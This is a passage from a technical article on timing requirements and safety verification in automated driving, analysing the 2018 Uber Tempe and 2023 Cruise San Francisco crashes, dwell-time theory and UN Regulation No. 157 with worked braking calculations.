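Ivanov and colleagues found that a proof does not protect against such errors. Their lidar model assumed that every ray returns the distance to a wall, but in the real hallway some rays bounced off shiny surfaces and returned nothing. The car crashed in 11 of 120 runs with most of those surfaces covered, and in 44 of 120 with them uncovered. One controller that had passed verification crashed in all ten of its runs with the surfaces uncovered.

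The surroundings of a road car are also unknown in advance. In the SOTERIA study, the track is fixed and has no obstacles, so engineers can calculate the limits beforehand. For unknown surroundings, Wilson and colleagues suggest that the vehicle calculate its own limit while driving, from its speed and the obstacles its sensors detect. But the vehicle first has to detect the danger in slow mode, which can take 170 ms with the prototype's timing, and the mode change then takes up to 300 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels 6.5 m in those 470 ms. Slow mode therefore has to be fast enough to react to a pedestrian who steps out without warning, which reduces the benefit of having two modes.

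Each additional road user also enlarges the space of possible states. A grid that divides each of the small car's five motion variables into 100 values has 10¹⁰ cells. Adding a second car with five variables raises the number to 10²⁰. A road car's computer adds states too, because many programs run at once on several processor cores. The cores may never all be idle at the same time, in which case the prototype's rule for changing modes would no longer work.

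Researchers reduce the problem in different ways. Huang and Kang (2019), in *Formal Analysis of Hybrid-Dynamic Timing Behaviors in Cyber-Physical Systems*, translated a model of an unmanned boat, including its continuous motion, into formulas for a solver. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides an F1Tenth track into segments and treats each as a scenario in which the car moves from one grid position to the next. Dividing the route this way suits a closed circuit better than a city with changing traffic.

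In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) replace the grid with a neural network trained to estimate which states make a crash unavoidable under the worst possible disturbances. They use it to correct the car's commands before the car reaches such a state. Their version for F1Tenth racing handles more than 16,000 input values, works on tracks it was not trained on and has prevented collisions on a real car. The network only approximates the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so it lacks the strong numerical guarantees of grid methods.

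## The 2018 Tempe crash: a one-second delay and a disabled emergency brake

Feng and colleagues' network is designed to keep a car out of states in which a crash is unavoidable. Uber's self-driving test vehicles were programmed to sound an alert and slow down gently once they were in such a state. One of them did this on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

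The vehicle was a Volvo XC90, an SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An Uber operator in the driver's seat had to supervise the software and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the vehicle's logs and videos.

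### Tracked for 5.6 seconds

The software first detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 m ahead.

| Time before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
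| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; an alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | The operator turns the steering wheel, which disengages the software |

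The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed before the impact, mostly or entirely because of a planned right turn at the next junction.

To predict where an object would go, the software combined a typical goal for its class with its *tracking history*, the positions where the software had already seen it. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the existing tracking history and started a new one.

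This hid the pedestrian's sideways movement. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 9 m across the road between detection and impact, or roughly 1.6 m per second. Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was heading for the SUV's lane.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, the software's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber could have foreseen the situation, because its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators encountered jaywalkers on the road and trained for them.

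### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a *jerk* (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. At 1.2 s before impact, the SUV had about 22 m left, and stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 8.4 m/s². The software then withheld its planned braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*.

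This timing requirement sets a minimum delay instead of a maximum. Hard braking may start no sooner than 1,000 ms after the software recognises an emergency. Uber introduced the delay because the software was still in development and might make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over.

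The concern about false alarms was reasonable, given the risk of rear-end collisions. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them.

However, the software did not alert the operator when the second began, so it only helped an operator who was already watching the road.

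When the one-second delay ended, the software checked whether it could still prevent the collision within its limits on deceleration and jerk. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. In Tempe, the SUV had less than 4 m left by then. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 46 m/s², about five times what the tyres could deliver. The alert sounded 0.2 s before impact, and the operator braked 0.7 s after impact.

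The one-second wait practically rules out hard braking for an obstacle that stays in the lane. The wait starts only when the braking needed to avoid a collision already exceeds the limits, and after another second at a steady speed the car would need to brake even harder. The software could therefore brake hard after the wait only if the hazard had moved or the software had misjudged it.

The decision not to brake hard in an unavoidable crash fits the same reasoning. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies and did not want a doubtful detection to trigger extreme manoeuvres. But braking can reduce the impact speed even when it can't prevent a collision, and the rule did not account for this benefit. Ignoring jerk, a car at 43.2 mph needs 26.6 m to stop at 7 m/s². Uber's software would therefore brake and stop in time for a stationary obstacle 27 m ahead. If the obstacle was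 26 m ahead, braking at once would reduce the impact speed to about 10 km/h, but the software would wait a second and the car would hit the obstacle at close to full speed.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in software still under development. But it concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, stated that emergency braking was not enabled at all under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrected both points.

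### Impact speed with earlier braking

The logged speeds give the distance left when the software recognised the emergency. The SUV travelled 18.7 m during the second of suppression and 3.6 m in the remaining 0.2 s, a total of 22.3 m. If it starts to brake after a delay *t*, its impact speed follows from the stopping-distance formula:

v_impact² = v² − 2a(D − v·t)

Here *v* is 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph), *D* is 22.3 m and *a* is Uber's limit of 7 m/s². With immediate braking, the impact speed is 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h (17 mph), and the SUV would have hit the pedestrian with about a fifth of the energy it had in the actual crash. With a delay of 0.3 s, the impact speed is 11.9 m/s, or 43 km/h (27 mph).

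This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, but Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ meant the software needed 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s². The table shows the effect of this gradual build-up and includes the stronger braking of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) that police found the SUV capable of on that road.

| Braking | Starts at once | Starts after 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m/s², reached instantly | Stops less than 2 m short of the pedestrian | 31 km/h (19 mph) |
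| 7 m/s², reached instantly | 28 km/h (17 mph) | 43 km/h (27 mph) |
| 7 m/s², built up at 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h (23 mph) | 49 km/h (31 mph) |
| 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h (35 mph) | 62 km/h (39 mph) |

With the jerk limit Uber then used, removing the one-second delay would have made only a modest difference. To stop the car within the limits on jerk and deceleration, the software would have had to recognise the danger about 2.2 s before impact.

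The figures also assume that the SUV was travelling at a steady speed before it braked, although it was already slowing gently for its turn. If the braking had added to that slowing, the 56 km/h would fall to about 49 km/h. Another assumption is that the pedestrian stayed in the SUV's path, but a slower SUV would have arrived later, and she might have walked clear of it.

The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* gives a similar estimate, which Humphreys, a researcher at the University of Texas, made from the preliminary figures. Humphreys estimates that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 s, which matches a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² for exactly that time. The calculation from distance gives a lower speed because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance and so has more time to slow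 down.

### Volvo's emergency brake

The SUV had a second system that could have braked. Volvo equips the XC90 with City Safety, which detects pedestrians and cyclists, warns the driver of an impending collision, and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. City Safety was on when the operator drove but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took over. This switching followed an exclusion rule like those of the sign-reading car.

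Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two technical reasons for the rule:

- Their radars used the same frequencies, so the systems were likely to misinterpret each other's signals.
- The SUV's brake module had no way of setting priorities if both systems sent it braking commands.

The second problem can be solved while both systems keep monitoring the road, as long as there is a rule for choosing which system's command the brakes follow, like the one in Autoware's gate. Uber and Volvo adopted this solution after the crash by working out which system has priority in which circumstances. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency.

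The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities removed a layer of safety. Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's system, which would also brake even when that could only make a crash less severe.

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 s and braked 1.4 s before the original time of impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, because the slower SUV gave the pedestrian time to walk out of its path. In the other three, the SUV hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

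These results may be optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about 43 to 45 mph, while City Safety's pedestrian function is designed for speeds up to 43 mph. The function can reduce speed by at most 28 mph, so braking from 43 mph would leave an impact speed of at least 15 mph, compared with less than 10 mph in the simulation.

However, a physical test supports the main conclusion. The British organisation Thatcham Research drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

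The NTSB has since asked another manufacturer for the opposite of Uber's rule. In April 2026, after an investigation of fatal crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania, NTSB (2026) urged Ford to require automatic emergency braking to be on in new vehicles when its hands-free system, BlueCruise, is driving. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on using the two kinds of system together. ArcaMax reports that drivers could turn emergency braking off while using BlueCruise. Ford responded that the braking system had not been found to be a factor in either crash, and that BlueCruise has required it to be on since version 1.4.

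### The operator and the changes at Uber

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by a personal phone, which was streaming a television show, and so failed to monitor the road and the software. While the SUV was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The last of these glances began 6 s before impact and lasted about 5 s.

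An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash. Action suppression depended on such an operator, but Uber had reason to doubt it would have one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the in-vehicle videos. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

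The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to protect against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that the pedestrian contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona by overseeing testing insufficiently.

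Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, with two people in each vehicle and a camera system that warns a distracted operator. It had also changed the software:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Action suppression | 1 second | None |
| Hard braking in an unavoidable crash | No | Yes |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
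| Tracking history after a change of class | Ignored | Used |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk | No assumed goal | May intend to cross |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drives | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph (72 km/h) | 25 mph (40 km/h) |

Uber reported that removing the suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, the software has more time to check a doubtful detection at a given distance than it would at 45 mph, so the result doesn't show how often it would brake unnecessarily at the higher speed.

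Uber also reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 s before it. From that point, a deceleration of about 2.6 m/s² is enough to stop. With the pedestrian's path predicted correctly, the situation would never have met Uber's definition of an emergency, so the emergency rules would not have applied.

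Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. In April 2024, the NTSB closed its recommendation that the group finish setting up a safety management system.

### What a latency check would have caught

Whether a timing check would have caught the problem depends on which two events it measures between. A limit on computing time, from a sensor reading to the resulting classification or plan, would probably have been met. The log does not give computing times, but some of its entries are only 0.1 s apart, and the software reported no faults. A limit on data age would probably have been met too, because the software kept taking in fresh readings, although it wrongly ignored the older ones.

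Suppose engineers had instead required the car to brake hard within 200 ms of recognising an emergency, the same limit the sign-reading car has for stop signs. Checking this requirement would have caught the one-second suppression. It would also have caught the decision not to brake hard at all, but only if the check counted a missing response as a violation. The software would have passed a check that measured the delay only when hard braking occurred, because it never braked hard. It would also have passed a check against Uber's own specification, because it did what its designers intended.

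A limit on the time from first detecting the pedestrian to starting to brake would have caught the failure as a whole. From 107 m away, the SUV could have waited 4.0 s and still stopped in time by braking at 7 m/s². The software took 4.4 s to recognise the emergency and at least 5.4 s to respond. To find this before a crash, engineers would have had to test with someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The test equipment would have had to start the timer, because the software had not identified the object it detected as a pedestrian. The result would still not have shown which part of the software to repair.

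Checking these limits would not have revealed that Volvo's emergency brake was off, although checking the exclusion rule would have confirmed that it was, as intended.

The changing classes call for a different kind of rule, which Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) motivate with the Tempe crash in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. The software must assign a class to every new object within one second, and the class must then stay the same until the object disappears. In tracking the pedestrian, the software would have broken this rule no later than 4.2 s before impact, which was three seconds before it recognised the emergency.

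But Uber's software treated the pedestrian as a new object each time her class changed. A check that relied on the software's own list of objects could therefore have counted her as several short-lived objects, none of which changed class, and reported no violation. The check needs a separate way to identify detections of the same object, such as whether they overlap from one frame to the next, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues' notation can express. The rule also does not require the class to be correct, so software that classified the pedestrian as a bicycle for all 5.6 seconds would have passed.

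## The 2023 San Francisco crash: moving again after an emergency stop

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board hit a woman in San Francisco. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which never braked hard before it hit a pedestrian, the robotaxi braked hard, though too late, and stopped less than two seconds after hitting her. It then moved again with her underneath.

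Most of the technical evidence comes from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and published with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre on law and technology, cautions that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The published times and speeds are still detailed enough to test a reversion limit against. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined them into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

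### Two stops, seven seconds apart

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. The pedestrian was crossing the road ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Time from impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
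| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.41 s | – | The robotaxi's software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | It commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 s | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | – | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
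| 3.8 s | – | The left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 s | – | The software registers a wheel fault |
| 8.8 s | 0 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The software tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. It then repeatedly lost track of her, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 s before the self-driving car hit her. It braked because something occupied the road ahead, and it treated unidentified objects as possible people.

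The robotaxi commanded braking 0.53 s after she landed in the lane. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her only if it had requested braking at the moment she landed, when it was 6.55 m from the point of impact. The stopping-distance formula gives a similar result. Braking at 7 m/s² from 18.4 mph takes 4.8 m, and the car covers the other 1.7 m in 0.2 s, about the time the brakes might need to respond, which leaves no time for computing. With a computing delay of 200 ms, the car would have hit her at about 17 km/h instead of 30.

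If the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, it would have had another 2.1 s. Exponent concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk.

### How the software chose to pull over

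After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed. The complete table of responses is redacted, but two entries are clear from this crash. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop, after which the car stayed where it was. The software classed this crash as a side collision, which called for an "outermost lane stop", meaning the car pulled over to the edge of the road.

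The software estimated where the impact occurred from the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidars could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car.

The car's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice. The collision software sorted objects into only two groups, one for vehicles and large objects and one for people and small objects, and it put anything unidentified in the second. The car therefore pulled over after a collision that its rules treated as a collision with a person.

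The second error was in the robotaxi's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane and could not pull over any further, but because of the wrong label, the software determined that it had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place.

Koopman (2024) explains in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the car sent a request for human help to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. Staff there were connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

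The car stopped because the pedestrian's body was holding it back, which made one rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others. The software interpreted this as a fault in the car. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but it took three seconds, while hard braking from 7.7 mph takes half a second. Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of this fault level provides for slowing down gradually. If the software had not detected a wheel fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

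### Would a 500 ms limit have helped?

The software used the wrong condition for deciding whether to move again. The condition depended on the side of the impact, which the software had inferred from data recorded before the impact. The published parts of the analysis describe no step at which later evidence could reverse the decision, although such evidence existed. The front wheel had run over something, the sensors briefly detected legs, and one of the side cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout.

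Requirement R9 for the sign-reading car calls for 500 ms between an emergency stop and a return to automatic running. Its effect in the San Francisco crash depends on when the 500 ms begins.

| Minimum time | Counted from | Earliest permitted movement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | The brake command | 0.25 s after impact | None; the car moved at 1.83 s |
| 500 ms | The impact | 0.5 s after impact | None |
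| 500 ms | The first standstill | 2.28 s after impact | The dragging starts 0.45 s later |
| 10 s | The first standstill | 11.78 s after impact | Remote staff have a few seconds in which to intervene |

R9 might not have applied, because it covers only a return to normal driving after an emergency stop. Cruise's software had instead selected a pull-over, which is a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A rule for this situation has to be triggered by the collision, whatever mode the software selects next.

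Waiting longer would not have freed the pedestrian. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they got her out. A required wait long enough to cover the rescue would have to exceed those eight minutes, and the car would block the lane for just as long after every minor collision.

A condition can cover both cases. The car may not move until the software has established that nobody is near or under it, or until a person authorizes the movement. In UPPAAL's notation:

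```
A[] (moving && stoppedAfterCollision) imply released
```

The variable `stoppedAfterCollision` becomes true when the car first stops after a collision. `released` becomes true when the area is known to be clear or a person gives permission. Both reset to false at every new collision, so an old permission cannot carry over.

"Clear" is difficult to define. If it means that the software is not tracking anyone nearby, the robotaxi would have met the condition, because it had lost track of the pedestrian. The condition must require positive evidence that the area is clear, and the car must stay in place when information is missing. Koopman recommends that the car not move until the positions of all vulnerable people, including anyone who might be under it, are unambiguous. One way to apply this is to require the software to account for everyone it was tracking shortly before the collision.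 If a pedestrian disappeared from the record next to the moving car, that would then be a reason to stay stopped.

How much human permission helps depends on what information the person has. The first clip the remote staff received lasted three seconds and showed only the impact, and Cruise initially rated the accident as minor. Someone who saw only that clip might have let the car move again. The permission screen would also have to show the side camera's view of the pedestrian's legs.

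### Why engineers use minimum times

Minimum times help against brief, random errors. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent. The chance of missing the person in ten frames in a row, which is 500 ms for the sign-reading car, is one in ten billion. But the misses in San Francisco had a common cause. The pedestrian was where the lidars could not see, so a hundred more frames might have made no difference.

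A second reason, from control theory, is that a car can become unstable if it switches too quickly between two controllers, even if each is stable by itself. In this invented example, *p* and *q* are two errors in the car's motion, such as its sideways position and its heading, measured on comparable scales. A prime marks the rate of change per second.

- Mode A: p′ = −10p + 100q and q′ = −10q
- Mode B: p′ = −10p and q′ = −10q + 100p

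In mode A, *q* decays, but it increases *p* while it lasts. If the car starts with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, then *p* = 100·t·e^(−10t), which rises to 3.7 at 100 ms and falls to 0.34 by 500 ms. Mode B works the same way with the two errors swapped. The next table shows the larger error when the car alternates between the modes.

| Time in each mode | After one period | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
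| 100 ms | 3.7 | 13.7 | 50.8 |
| 500 ms | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

When the car switches modes every 100 ms, each switch comes when the error is at its peak, and the next mode amplifies it further. With regular switching, the errors shrink if the car spends more than about 360 ms in each mode, a minimum that control engineers call a *dwell time*.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the minimum need not hold for every single switch. It is enough that the number of switches *N* in any period of length *T* satisfies

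N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for a few switches in quick succession. Suppose that some measure of the error shrinks at a rate of at least λ in every mode and grows by at most a factor μ at each switch. Over a period *T*, the switches can multiply it by at most μ^(N₀ + T/τ), while the modes reduce it by a factor of at least e^(λT). The reduction wins in the long run if τ > ln μ/λ.

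The allowance N₀ matters for emergency stops because the car must be able to stop again at once if a new obstacle appears just after it resumes driving. A strict minimum time in every mode would forbid this second stop, but a minimum average time permits it. Engineers can also apply the minimum only to leaving emergency stop, as R9 does.

Dwell time guarantees that the errors in the car's motion stay under control. It has no bearing on whether someone is under the car.

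### The danger of staying put

A stationary car can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, just beyond a bend or in the way of an ambulance. Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service in 2022, and that the cars were accused of interfering with emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this criticism may be why Cruise had its cars pull over so quickly, although the only reason given in the published analysis is to reach a "minimal risk condition", the stable stop at the end of a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

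Unnecessary stops also cause collisions. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, found that hard braking by Zoox robotaxis had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. A rule that keeps the car stopped after every suspected impact therefore needs a reliable impact detector.

A rule that holds a car until a condition is met can also hold it indefinitely, for example if the sensors are damaged and the remote connection fails. A timer could then trigger a call for help, but it should not release the car. If someone may be trapped, a person who can see the scene needs to decide whether to move the car or leave it in traffic. Koopman considers a brief wait for remote staff justified after any detected collision, regardless of public pressure to clear the road.

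### The recall and later rules

California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, after the state's motor vehicle department accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the recall filing, the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. Cruise wrote that the updated software would have kept the robotaxi where it was. The company did not explain in the filing whether the update locates impacts better or makes the car stay put after more types of collision, and it mentioned no new condition for moving again.

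Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. If such collisions happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%. Road testing on that scale could easily have missed the fault, but a test with a dummy in front of the bumper would have targeted it directly. NBC Miami reports that Cruise later left the robotaxi business.

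A similar fault appeared at Zoox in May 2025. An electric scooter hit a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco, and its rider fell beside the car. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying at certain places right next to the car when it was moving below 0.5 m/s. Zoox updated its 270 vehicles within two weeks. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, the company said the update improves tracking and further prevents movement when a vulnerable person is near. That restriction is a condition rather than a time limit, but it still depends on detecting the person. Zoox's cars also have a separate impact detector that alerts remote staff. The recall report does not mention whether the car waits for their answer, which Cruise's car did not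 do.

Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a vehicle that has been in an accident must also aim to stop and perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It may not resume normal operation until its own checks, an operator on board or a remote operator has confirmed that it is in a safe operational state. These rules might not have prevented the dragging. Cruise's car was performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre, not resuming normal operation, and the rules call for a stop in the safest possible place, which can mean pulling over. The vehicle may also confirm its own state, and Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The rules require the software to give the highest priority to protecting human life, but they do not specify a check for people under the car.

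A United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The database's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for UN guidance on behaviour after a collision. The proposal would allow an exception when a vehicle must move before anyone can verify the state of its driving system, and would clarify that a road safety agent may be permitted to drive the vehicle manually.

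## UN Regulation No. 157: timing and mode rules in law

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer and keep their distance on a motorway while a driver sits ready to take over. This is an easier case than a robotaxi, which must operate without a driver. The regulation sets numerical values for some of the timing and mode rules that Uber, Cruise and Autoware's developers chose for themselves.

### What the regulation covers and how approval works

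*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies to *automated lane keeping systems*. Once the driver switches it on, such a system controls steering and speed for long periods without further input. It may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original text of January 2021 limited the speed to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h two years later. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

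Under *type approval*, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle to a technical service, the organisation that conducts the tests. If the design meets the requirements, the authority grants approval, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise it. In June 2025, 59 parties applied the regulation, according to a vote record listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2025). The authority can later check, normally every two years, whether production cars match the approved type, and may withdraw the approval if they don't.

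Four supplements have since changed the 2023 text. They cover lane changes, data recording, electromagnetic interference and the system's status after the engine starts. Their published summaries list no change to the time limits discussed here.

### At least ten seconds to take over

When the system can no longer continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. The system must make the warning more urgent no later than 4 s after the demand starts. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand".

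The ten seconds are a minimum, to give the driver time to respond. The regulation sets no maximum, so a car that waited a minute would not break this rule.

The car may start the manoeuvre immediately in a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The failure of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The manufacturer declares which failures trigger an immediate manoeuvre.

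At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in ten seconds. It needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s², the deceleration that a minimal-risk manoeuvre should normally not exceed. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the transition demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which at this speed means at least 524 m ahead. The system may detect unexpected roadworks only 150 m ahead, the minimum detection range at this speed. The car covers that distance in about four seconds, so the system has to deal with the roadworks itself while it waits for the driver. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep operating during the transition.

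If the driver loses consciousness, the car can drive for another 55 s, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop, without breaking any of these time limits. The system treats the driver as available as long as at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, have each confirmed it in the last 30 s. After that, it can warn the driver for up to 15 s before it must issue the transition demand, and another 10 s must pass before it starts the manoeuvre.

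### The cut-in rule

The most precise timing rule covers a slower vehicle that moves into the car's lane. *Time to collision* (TTC) is the distance between the two vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds, v_rel. The car must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m inside the lane. Two conditions apply. The other vehicle must keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that moment.

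Multiplying both sides by v_rel turns the rule into the stopping-distance formula, with a delay of 0.35 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s². Suppose a car at 100 km/h meets a vehicle cutting in at 64 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, so the limit is

10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s

which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m. The car closes 3.5 m of that gap during the delay and 8.3 m while it brakes. If the gap is 12 m, the car must avoid the collision. If it is 11 m, this rule does not apply, although the car must still do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

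The manufacturer can divide the time differently. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.3 m to lose the 10 m/s, so its brakes can take effect 0.56 s after the tyre crosses the line. A car that recognises the sideways movement as soon as it becomes visible has another 0.72 s to react. He and Shi's Autoware car took 522 ms on average to reach a driving decision. If it braked at 6 m/s² and began to react only when the tyre crossed the line, it would be too slow. With the extra 0.72 s, its average pass would be fast enough, but its slowest pass of 1,418 ms would not.

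The required detection ranges imply another time limit. UNECE bases them on a deceleration of 5 m/s², which leaves some distance for delays:

| Maximum speed | Required range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left for delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 27.8 m | 1.09 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49.4 m | 0.48 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130.4 m | 0.54 s |

The regulation defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal. By that definition, the system has already recognised the target when the half-second begins. The regulation sets no separate limit on the time from a camera image to a brake command, so a technical service can check only whether the whole car stops in time.

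### Who is in control

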